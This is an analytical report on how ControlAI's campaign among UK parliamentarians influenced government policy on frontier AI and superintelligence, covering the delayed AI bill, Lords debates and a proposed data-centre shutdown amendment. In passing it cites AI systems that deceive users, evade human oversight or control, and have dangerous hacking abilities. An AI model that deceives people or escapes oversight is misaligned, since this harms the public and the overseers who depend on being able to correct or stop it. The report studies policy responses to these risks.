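# The effect of ControlAI's parliamentary campaign on UK government AI policy

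## What the campaign asked for and what Labour had promised

ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. No such system exists yet. Since late 2024 the group's staff have individually briefed members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and asked each to sign a short public statement. The statement is milder than the group's own aim. Its signatories call on the government to keep a promise that the Labour Party made before it won the July 2024 general election to impose binding rules on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

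Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, and Leticia García Martínez leads its work with UK parliamentarians. According to ControlAI's *About Us* page, the group operates in Britain as a private company limited by guarantee, a common legal form for non-profits, and has a sister body in the United States. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of its backers. In the German Bundestag's lobby register (2026), the Washington entity declared donations of €110,001 to €120,000 for February to December 2025 and named one donor, Secure Future Research. That entry does not cover the British company. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that about $50 million a year would give them a real chance of securing an international prohibition within a few years.

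### The campaign statement

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page gives the full text, which is four sentences long. In the first, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This refers to a one-sentence declaration from 2023, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On a strict reading, a legislator who signs the campaign statement affirms only that these people said this, but ControlAI treats a signature as an acknowledgement of the risk itself.

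The second sentence is a concession that specialised AI, for instance in science and medicine, is good for growth, innovation and public services, so a member can sign without being against AI. The strongest claim follows: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The word "would" presents this as certain, and there is no exception for a system under friendly control. The statement does not define superintelligence, but ControlAI's home page defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, a definition based on power rather than mental ability.

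The campaign's text ends with its request, which is that the UK keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" so that it can have the benefits and limit the risks. It does not mention a ban. *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation to prevent extinction* (Hersey, 2025), a trade press report, also described the campaign as a call on the government to deliver on an existing commitment. That framing probably made signing easier. A Labour backbencher could sign without departing from the manifesto they had stood on, and a Conservative such as Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, could use the text to press Labour to keep its promise.

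ControlAI's requests to signatories changed over time. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, writes that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that as members learned about the subject she could move on to the case for prohibition. A signature is therefore evidence of support for regulation but not for a ban on superintelligence, although some signatories later said they wanted one.

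### The promise

The Labour Party's manifesto for the July election, *Change* (2024), promised that Labour would make AI safer by "introducing binding regulation" for the few firms that build the most capable models (p. 35). The same sentence promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Most of the surrounding text is about growth: support for the AI sector, fewer planning barriers to data centres, and a National Data Library. The manifesto does not mention superintelligence.

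On 17 July, two weeks after the election, the new government set out its programme in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads to open a session of Parliament. The government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose requirements on "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". This was already weaker than the manifesto, in which Labour had committed to "introducing" regulation, not just to seeking to establish whatever legislation was appropriate.

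The official papers support this reading. In the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), most of the legislative pledges include the name of a bill in square brackets, but the AI sentence does not. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), a book of briefing notes from the same day, describes each planned bill and lists no AI bill. In his introduction to it, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote only of harnessing AI "as we look to strengthen safety frameworks". The list does include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which a signatory later tried to add powers to shut down AI systems. Euronews (2024) reported at the time that an AI bill had been a common prediction before the speech, and UKTN (2024) pointed out that the wording was not an explicit commitment to one.

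Labour had promised a frontier AI bill, a law for developers of the most powerful models, but ministers had published no text. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* found no hint of the bill's contents in the speech or the briefing notes. The best guide was what Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in opposition. According to Bird & Bird, he had proposed a statutory code in February 2024 that would require AI companies to share the results of their safety tests. Companies were already doing some of this under voluntary commitments. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* summarised Labour's plan as keeping the voluntary codes, giving them legal force, and requiring frontier developers to release their safety data. Kyle had also spoken of a duty to report plans to train models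 beyond certain capabilities, of safety testing under independent oversight, and of strict information security.

The bill people expected would have required disclosure and testing from a handful of firms, and was far narrower than the European Union's AI Act. None of those duties would by itself have forbidden a company to build superintelligence, so a government could have passed the whole bill and still disagreed with the third sentence of the campaign statement. Because Labour made its promise before ControlAI had briefed any parliamentarians, the campaign could at most have influenced what happened to the promise afterwards.

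### From a cold email to a speech in Parliament

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) dates ControlAI's first briefings to September 2024 and the systematic effort to November. She says ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament. At first she looked for members with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then she wrote to members cold, following up repeatedly if they didn't answer. Many were willing to meet, which she attributes to their lack of staff. An MP typically has three to five, most of them busy with constituency work, and some members of the Lords have none. About 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

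Briefings lasted about 45 minutes and usually involved two people from ControlAI. García Martínez would show the member the names on the 2023 declaration, so that the claim about extinction came from Hinton or Altman rather than from her. She then explained that developers train AI systems on data rather than programming their abilities line by line, and do not fully understand the result. She also brought press cuttings, research on models that deceive their users, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI had commissioned, in which 87 per cent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

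Then she asked the member to sign. Parliamentary staff had warned the group that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but by May 2025 about one in three of the members she had met had done so. ControlAI published the signatories' names and photographs on its website and asked them to introduce it to colleagues. It also gave the public an online tool for writing to their MPs.

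Signing was meant to lead to further action by members. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author list the steps as outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. (They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare the conflict of interest.) After one member interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, she began raising practical next steps earlier. ControlAI says on its page about its British work that it advises members on legislation, amendments and debates.

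ControlAI also says that it prepared "a full draft bill" with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to No 10, the prime minister's office. It invites any willing MP to introduce the bill in Parliament. It describes the bill as "surgical" and aimed at frontier AI systems, but its statement page does not set out the clauses. The account of the presentation to No 10 is ControlAI's own, and presenting a draft does not show that officials used it.

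Most of this effort went into people who do not make government policy. In government disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. They note that this is not a like-for-like comparison, since ControlAI concentrated on Parliament and the companies on ministers. The campaign could therefore reach the government mainly through what its supporters could do in Parliament.

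### What a backbencher can do

A backbencher is a member who holds no ministerial post and does not speak for a party's front bench. Written questions are the easiest tool for a backbencher to use. Any MP or peer can put one to a department, and a minister must publish an answer, usually within a week or two. The answers are more useful than the number of questions, which shows little beyond the effort of asking. Each answer is a dated record of the government's position, and a change in wording can be the first sign of a change in policy.

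Debates work similarly. A member of the Lords can obtain a debate on a subject such as superintelligence, in which other peers speak and a minister has to reply. In the Commons, a committee of backbenchers allots time for such debates, many of them in a side chamber called Westminster Hall. Debates put ministers on the record, but they do not change the law or oblige the government to act.

Select committees are cross-party groups of backbenchers who examine a department or a subject. They question witnesses, including ministers, and publish reports with recommendations. By convention, the government replies within about two months. It can reject every recommendation, and it often accepts some while saying that existing policy already covers them.

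A member who wants to change the law needs a bill, either their own or someone else's. A government bill has a formal first reading, a debate on its principle at second reading, a line-by-line examination in committee, a report stage at which the whole House can consider further amendments, and a third reading. It then goes through much the same stages in the other House, and both Houses must agree on the text before it can receive royal assent and become law. Any MP can table an amendment within the bill's subject, including a "new clause" that would add a section. Tabling an amendment only puts its text on the official paper. At report stage the Speaker selects which amendments MPs will debate, and many proposers withdraw theirs after hearing the minister's reply. If they insist on a vote, a government with a majority normally wins. The Lords defeat governments more often, but the Commons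 can reverse those defeats.

A backbench MP can also introduce a bill. Under the Ten Minute Rule, the MP speaks for up to ten minutes in favour of introducing it, one opponent may speak for as long against, and the House decides. If the MP wins, the bill gets only its first reading. It then needs time on one of the Fridays set aside for backbenchers' bills, normally thirteen in a session, when bills from MPs who won places in an annual ballot come first. If time runs out before the bill is debated, a single MP can stop it from going forward that day by calling out "object". Very few Ten Minute Rule bills become law. MPs mostly use them for publicity or to show ministers that an idea has support, which is relevant to the backbencher's bill to ban superintelligence that appears in September 2026.

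The government controls the Commons timetable, and its business comes first on most days. A bill that ministers do not want will therefore rarely get the time it needs, however many members have signed a statement supporting it. The AI pledge did not name a bill, and even a bill named in the King's Speech may not be introduced. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that the 2024 speech included a bill on protecting public venues from terrorism, which the previous government had listed in its own last speech but not introduced.

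### Where an effect could show

The campaign could have an effect at four levels. The lowest is attention in Parliament, meaning questions, debates and speeches about superintelligence that would not otherwise have taken place. The second is the language ministers use, for instance if they begin to speak of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop it. The third is a government proposal, such as a consultation, a draft bill or an amendment in a minister's name, and the fourth is law. ControlAI can do much to raise attention in Parliament by itself, but it needs ministers to act to get a government proposal or a law.

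Influence on ministers is also harder to trace than influence on Parliament. ControlAI says in its *2025 Impact report* that it "sparked" two debates in the Lords. That claim is fairly easy to test, because peers can say who briefed them and why they asked for the debates. A new sentence in a minister's speech, however, could come from officials, allied governments, scientists, AI companies or recent news. García Martínez herself names two outside causes of Parliament's growing interest: harms such as sexualised deepfakes, which had become hard to ignore, and the visible speed of AI development.

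Sometimes a minister's statements helped the campaign. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, when the campaign was a few months old, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". García Martínez quotes this to parliamentarians as independent support for her case, not as a success of the campaign.

The signatures may also reflect selection, since the members most likely to accept a meeting and sign may be those who already worried about AI and would have spoken up anyway. A lack of movement does not prove that the campaign failed either, because without the campaign, ministers under pressure from industry might have dropped the promise sooner. The order of events is weaker evidence of influence than a minister citing the signatories as a reason for acting, a government text repeating distinctive wording from ControlAI's drafts, or a shift in policy when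 nothing else was pushing in that direction.

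## November 2024 to December 2025: signatures grew and the bill was put off

By 6 February 2025, about three months after ControlAI started its systematic briefings, 16 lawmakers from the two main parties had signed the campaign statement. Time's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* reported that Labour had repeatedly delayed the frontier AI bill while trying to restore growth. In January, Keir Starmer had announced that AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI complained to the magazine that ministers were sidelining their promises "for the shiny attraction of growth".

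### The bill grows and then disappears

A second explanation for the delay came on 24 February, when the Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that ministers had put the bill off to align with the Trump administration. A Labour source told the paper that the government was reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI firms. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had attacked "excessive regulation" at an AI summit in Paris earlier that month. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reported that ministers did not plan to publish the bill before the summer. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, feared that they were trying to please Washington. The Guardian's sources were anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than a minister's own words. The explanation is also hard to separate from the growth argument, since many of the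 AI firms that Britain wanted to attract were American. On the day of the Guardian's report, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, sent the Commons a written statement on AI risks that did not mention a bill.

On 7 June the Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025) reported that ministers had delayed the bill again, by at least a year, so that a larger law could cover both safety and copyright. The copyright dispute was about whether AI companies may train their models on books, music and other works without the owners' permission. In 2024, according to the trade publication Computing, Kyle had assured tech firms that the bill would deal only with the most advanced models and would not be a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which everybody adds an extra measure. After June, rules for a handful of developers had to wait for a settlement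 between the AI companies and the creative industries. ControlAI wanted a "surgical" bill, so the government had moved away from its request even before dropping the plan.

In September Liz Kendall replaced Kyle. PoliticsHome's opinion piece *The stakes are too high* (2025), published on 9 September, urged her to deliver the bill and cited Kyle's assurance in July 2024 that the government remained committed to AI legislation. There is little sign that Kendall brought a different policy, though a new secretary of state often means some delay. She later told the science committee that her vision and Kyle's were "completely in alignment". Her first priority was growth, then better public services, then children's online safety and skills for a changing job market.

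On 17 November a peer asked in the Lords about AI legislation. The minister replied that the government does not speculate about future sessions and that she could not confirm "the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). She added that it would be premature to settle even the nature of the legislation before the talks on copyright had finished. Copyright is therefore the only cause of delay that a minister gave on the record. The ten speakers raised copyright, home-grown language models, digital identity and misinformation, and one peer asked about catastrophic incidents. Nobody mentioned superintelligence, although ControlAI had about 90 signatories by then.

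Onwurah got the clearest answer on 3 December, when she asked Kendall at a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing for a yes or no on whether there would be an AI bill (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill", and Onwurah replied that this sounded like a no.

Labour's manifesto pledge covered only a handful of companies, and the plan became broad only when ministers added copyright to it. Kendall rejected an all-encompassing bill but did not say what had happened to the narrower one. The possible legislation she discussed that morning was for children's safety online and for AI chatbots that the Online Safety Act does not cover.

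Politico reported that the bill was very unlikely. *December AI policy update* (2025), in the public relations magazine Influence, relied on that report but said in its headline that the government had scrapped the bill. Politico's wording is better, since Kendall did not formally withdraw the pledge. On copyright, Kendall (2025) gave Parliament only a progress report on 15 December, and she had told the committee that the full response would come by 18 March 2026.

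A later written answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, also gives a reason of principle for the delay. The government believed regulators should deal with "the vast majority of AI systems" at the point of use, so health regulators, for example, would oversee a medical tool. A frontier AI bill would instead put duties on the developer before anyone uses the model. The phrase "vast majority" allows for an exception, but ministers had stopped saying they would legislate for one.

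### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested advanced models, often before release, but had no power to make a company change or withhold one. Labour had said before the election that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, and 74 per cent of respondents in ControlAI's YouGov poll supported this. On 14 February 2025 Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the institute the AI Security Institute. His department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), contains no new legal powers.

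Kyle's department said that the institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would cooperate more closely with defence scientists and the national security agencies. The department also said the change would help growth, because public confidence would lead more people to use AI. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, to look for ways to use Anthropic's AI in public services.

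Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah that other programmes in his department would handle bias. He justified the new name by pointing to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Citing the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, he added a point missing from the press release, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Kyle (2025) told the Commons the same in a written statement that day.

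Critics doubted that this was only a change of name. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the government appeared to be pivoting away from safety towards national security. He connected this with its refusal, days earlier, to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. (In July the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government had agreed with much of the declaration but thought it gave too little practical clarity on global governance.) The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the partnership with defence scientists, which it took as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described a move towards the American approach of innovation without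 much regulation. It also said the institute would drop its focus on the risks of AI, which Kyle's letter contradicts. The complaint about bias is better founded, since a body that says it will not look at a subject has narrowed its public remit even if its staff carry on as before.

ControlAI is very unlikely to have influenced the renaming. Eight days earlier it had 16 signatories, none of whom ran a department, and a new team shared with the Home Office takes longer than a week to arrange. The change also did not give the campaign the binding rules it was asking for.

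The shared word "security" is more interesting, because the campaign statement had already applied it to superintelligence. But every example in the February announcement is of a person misusing AI, while ControlAI warns about systems that nobody controls. The two overlap only in Kyle's remarks about losing control of AI and about risks from the models themselves, and he cited Bengio's report for the latter. ControlAI also relies on Bengio, so a common source explains the resemblance better than influence in either direction. ControlAI may also have chosen the word "security" because it knew that governments respond to it.

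### What ministers told peers about superintelligence

In the autumn, signatories began asking ministers about superintelligence directly. Baroness Eaton, a Conservative, asked on 24 October whether the government had carried out a risk assessment of what superintelligent AI could mean for national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government on 7 November, in a reply that Parallel Parliament reproduces in full. She wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". She said that AISI was building an evidence base on the risks, including "the potential for loss of control presented by autonomous systems". She did not say whether anyone had done a risk assessment.

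Another question, which was closer to the campaign's demand, came on 29 October from a peer whom Parallel Parliament does not name. The peer asked what powers over superintelligent AI the government was considering in its plans for legislation. Lloyd replied on 12 November with the same sentence about taking the possibility seriously, and said that data protection, competition, equality and sectoral rules already apply to AI. She acknowledged that the most advanced systems posed "distinct opportunities and risks" and said the government would take further steps "where required", but she named no power that it was considering.

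Lord Robathan, also a Conservative, asked on 3 December what assessment the government had made of the risks of developing superintelligence. The answer of 17 December, also on Parallel Parliament, repeats the one given to Eaton, with the sentences reordered and the reference to fraud removed. Officials evidently had a standard text, and its substance had not changed after six weeks of questions.

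Eaton and Robathan are both on ControlAI's list of signatories. The list has no dates, but it seems to run roughly in order of signing, since Lord Goldsmith, whom ControlAI (2025) announced on 11 November as its ninetieth supporter, is about ninetieth on it. Both names come before his, so Robathan had probably signed before he asked his question, and Eaton may have. ControlAI hopes signatories will do this kind of thing, but neither peer has said publicly that ControlAI suggested the questions.

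The autumn answers went a little further than February's. Kyle had referred to the unknown extent of risks from the models themselves, and by November a minister was writing that the government took the possible development of superintelligence seriously. This is partly because of the questions, since a minister who is asked about superintelligence has to write something about it. Ministers also had better-placed sources than the campaign. In October the head of MI5 had warned of future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing. AISI, the government's own institute, was studying the same risk.

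### One hundred signatories

Most of the signatures came after the spring. García Martínez's first 70 or so briefings, up to mid-May, had produced roughly two dozen. There were 85 signatories in early November and more than 100 a month later. The success rate had also improved. Miotti, in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), puts it at about one in two of the UK lawmakers briefed. lgonza and the co-author, who are close to ControlAI, estimate that emails from its subscribers had produced only five to ten signatures by May 2026.

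ControlAI gave the news to the press four days after Kendall's answer to Onwurah. The Guardian reported on 7 December that the campaign was urging Starmer to show independence from the United States and rein in the development of superintelligence (*Scores of UK Parliamentarians Join Call to Regulate Most Powerful AI Systems*, 2025). The supporters included Viscount Camrose and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary. About 30 of the first hundred people on ControlAI's list are members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on bills at Westminster.

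There were also calls for an AI watchdog and minimum testing standards, neither of which is in the campaign statement. Testing standards would have suited the narrow bill that Kyle described before the election, and they are much milder than what ControlAI was by then publicly asking for. Miotti told Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, that countries "should prohibit the development of superintelligence" and start work on an international agreement to halt it everywhere.

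A spokesperson for the technology department told Friedman that "AI is already regulated in the UK" under a range of existing rules, that the government had been clear about the need for the country's laws to be ready for AI, and that its position "has not changed". The reply did not mention superintelligence or the manifesto. The hundred signatories had received a stock reply. Lloyd had used the first part of it in the Lords in November, and in January Parallel Parliament carried much the same list of existing rules in an answer about privacy and copyright. The claim that the government's position had not changed was also hard to reconcile with events, since the government had once promised binding rules for frontier developers and a minister would now name only "specific areas" for possible action.

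At the end of 2025 the campaign could point to more attention in Parliament. Besides the written questions, there was a hearing on 17 December, chaired by Lord Alton, a signatory. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who warns of extinction from superintelligence, gave evidence there to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The campaign's supporters had at least prompted ministers to write that they took superintelligence seriously. On legislation the government had moved in the other direction, and a coalition of backbenchers and peers had little influence over the reported reasons, which were growth, Washington and copyright. Miotti did not claim otherwise in his report on the year, where he counted signatures, briefings and debates and wrote that 2026 would be the year to turn them into "concrete policy change".

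## The first half of 2026: Lords debates and a shutdown amendment

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two short debates on superintelligence, and both peers who had requested them thanked ControlAI for its help. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January. He asked the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. These requests are not in the campaign statement, but they match ControlAI's own aims. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2026), Fairfax said the group had helped him prepare the speech.

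Twelve peers spoke before the minister. At least two of them, Lord Goldsmith and Viscount Camrose, had signed the campaign statement. Goldsmith supported a prohibition until somebody knows how to control such a system, and he asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick cited ControlAI's briefings when she said no technical solution was in sight. Baroness Kidron worried about dependence on American companies, and Baroness Bennett, who doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, talked about a power cut in Berlin. Camrose, who closed for the Conservatives, asked for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental tasks) and more international coordination, but he did not repeat the statement's request for binding regulation.

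Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted that some experts expect artificial general intelligence by 2030 and said ministers were preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. He did not take up any of Fairfax's three requests. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether regulating AI only where people use it gave "a free pass" to the developers of general models. Leong said ministers were still deciding at which level to regulate, and that he personally thought a single bill "to cover everything" would be very difficult. Like Kendall a month earlier, he was rejecting a broader bill than the one Labour had promised.

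### The moratorium debate

The Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath obtained the second debate, on 29 January, by asking what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He pointed out that countries had agreed nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in difficult times. He also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in Davos a week earlier that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined.

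In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), the ten peers who spoke are about evenly divided. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope". The Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster took a similar view, and Foster also thanked ControlAI. Clement-Jones, who had joined an international call for a prohibition, told the House about ControlAI's proposals, which included licences for advanced AI.

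Several of the doubters shared Hunt's fears. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and concluded that nobody could enforce one. Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would take far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would help North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, but Markham's point about hiding it also applies to a treaty that nobody can verify.

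Tarassenko wanted a consultation on regulating general AI, including whether to require companies to let AISI test their models. Labour had promised something close to this in its 2024 manifesto. Neville-Jones also wanted companies to have a duty to report what they were doing. A debate on the manifesto promise might therefore have united more of the speakers than a debate on a moratorium did.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that ministers were prepared to take further action but that she could not "speculate on any further legislation". She did not answer Tarassenko on compulsory testing, and she did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". She argued that Britain's ambition to be a global leader in developing and deploying AI would keep it "safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*,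 reported this as Lloyd's way of dismissing Hunt's proposal. ControlAI believes almost the opposite, that the race to develop AI is the danger.

Peers also raised superintelligence in oral questions. On 26 January the minister told Hunt that people still debated how to define it and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief). On 3 February Baroness Berger, whom Ahmed later described as leading the charge through ControlAI (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026), asked when it would arrive. Leong replied that some experts thought AI might overtake people by 2030, with significant effects on the British economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This went a little further than the November answers, though the date was the experts' estimate and significant effects can be good or bad. On legislation, he said only that the government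 would act "where necessary" and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

### Who started the debates

Peers had raised superintelligence on four days in less than four weeks, but nobody had mentioned it in the November exchange on AI legislation. ControlAI says it "sparked" two Lords debates, presumably those in January. The thanks in the transcripts support this claim, but they do not show that the debates would not have happened otherwise. Fairfax told the House that he had spoken on the subject two years earlier, which was before ControlAI briefed any parliamentarians, and that he had first raised it in his twenties.

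MPs had also debated AI safety without any visible help from ControlAI. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a Westminster Hall debate on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He thanked two people from PauseAI, a separate campaign group, among others, for helping him prepare, and he recommended the group's briefing to other MPs (Westminster Brief). By early May 2026, the backbench committee that allots debating time had approved another Westminster Hall debate, on the risks of advanced AI, but it had not yet taken place.

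### New clause 12

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the cyber bill, which the government introduced to protect essential services. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. NC12 would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The clause would not have created a shutdown power without those regulations.

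For there to be an emergency, the secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of a network or information system that the bill covers.
- An AI system running in a data centre has caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously.
- The compromise is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

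After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have seven days to report to Parliament and would have to try to arrange a debate in each House. Before any shutdown, data centre operators would need equipment that made one possible and a secure line to the minister, and they would have to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and prevent a repeat before restarting. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If the minister suspected such an offence, the regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation. Sobel told MPs that any operator who received a shutdown order could go to the court, but the text expressly grants that right only against the enforcement measures.

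The clause covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model that a company was still training or used only in its own laboratory would therefore not trigger the power, although ControlAI's warnings about loss of control also apply to such a model. NC12 was a way to respond to a disaster, but it would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence.

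NC12 would have required a report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency. The report would have to cover hostile uses of AI, autonomous cyberattacks, and the development of systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human control and destabilise world affairs. The clause mentions "superintelligent AI" only at the end, as an example of such systems. lgonza and the co-author call NC12 the first proposed UK legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, which is a generous description given that the clause only includes it in a list of topics for a report.

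They also write that Sobel drafted the clause with ControlAI's input. This account comes from people close to ControlAI, but it is plausible. The clause's wording is consistent with it, since the campaign statement also says that superintelligence would "compromise" national security. Sobel did not mention ControlAI when he spoke for the clause in June, although another Labour MP in the same debate, Graeme Downie, thanked a campaign group for its work on his amendments. In a later article, Sobel wrote that he had joined the parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules.

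UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven MPs as co-sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru, and Mohamed. At least two, John McDonnell (Labour) and Sir Desmond Swayne (Conservative), had signed the campaign statement.

### What the minister answered

The Commons reached the clause at report stage on 16 June. Sobel argued that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives ministers strong powers in extreme emergencies. He also cited Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. He said he would not push the clause to a vote but hoped the minister would consider adding it to the bill (Hansard, 2026). Melanie Ward, also Labour, said that people must be able to switch off AI systems that act outside human control "but currently we cannot".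 Luke Myer also supported last-resort powers for data centres.

Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the bill already let the secretary of state give orders to a regulated organisation when a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, created a national security risk. Such an order could require the organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model". Sobel asked Narayan to meet him and Ward, and Narayan agreed.

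Narayan's argument had some merit, because the bill brings data centres under regulation and a national security risk is a lower threshold than a catastrophe. But in his example an organisation stops using a model, which may leave the model running for everyone else. He did not offer the emergency exercises, the shutdown equipment or the regular reports on superintelligence. The power he described was already in the bill, so the campaign had gained an explanation and a meeting but no change to the text. The government did not propose its own amendment on AI emergencies until after the summer.

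The House never decided on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records votes on three other amendments. The government won each by at least 84 votes, and the bill then passed its third reading without a division. Sobel would almost certainly have lost a vote on NC12, and might then have found it harder to get a meeting.

Recent events also help to explain why the clause got a hearing. Ward mentioned that in the past week the Trump administration had restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Sobel had tabled NC12 three months earlier, but by June an MP could cite current events in support of it.

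### A new session and a lapsed plan

During the January debates Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that the parliamentary session was almost over and the promised rules for powerful models had not appeared. The next session began in May, and UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the government reintroduced the cyber bill on 14 May. The 2026 King's Speech does not appear to have contained a frontier AI bill. On 20 May an MP asked how the government would move beyond voluntary commitments from AI companies. Westminster Brief reports that the minister pointed to existing rules on the use of AI and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. A frontier AI bill would have been the obvious thing to mention if one had been on its way, and the government still had not introduced one by December.

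Ministers may have been considering more than they told Parliament. On 18 September the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had explored compulsory testing of AI models before release, and that the work then lapsed. A law requiring this testing would have met much of the manifesto promise.

Little connects this work to ControlAI. Supporters of the campaign asked for minimum testing standards in December 2025, but Kyle had already proposed a legal duty to share test results in February 2024, before the campaign existed. Lloyd did not mention compulsory testing when Tarassenko gave ministers the chance to. Ministers may also have thought the voluntary system was good enough. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

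### How good was the recruitment?

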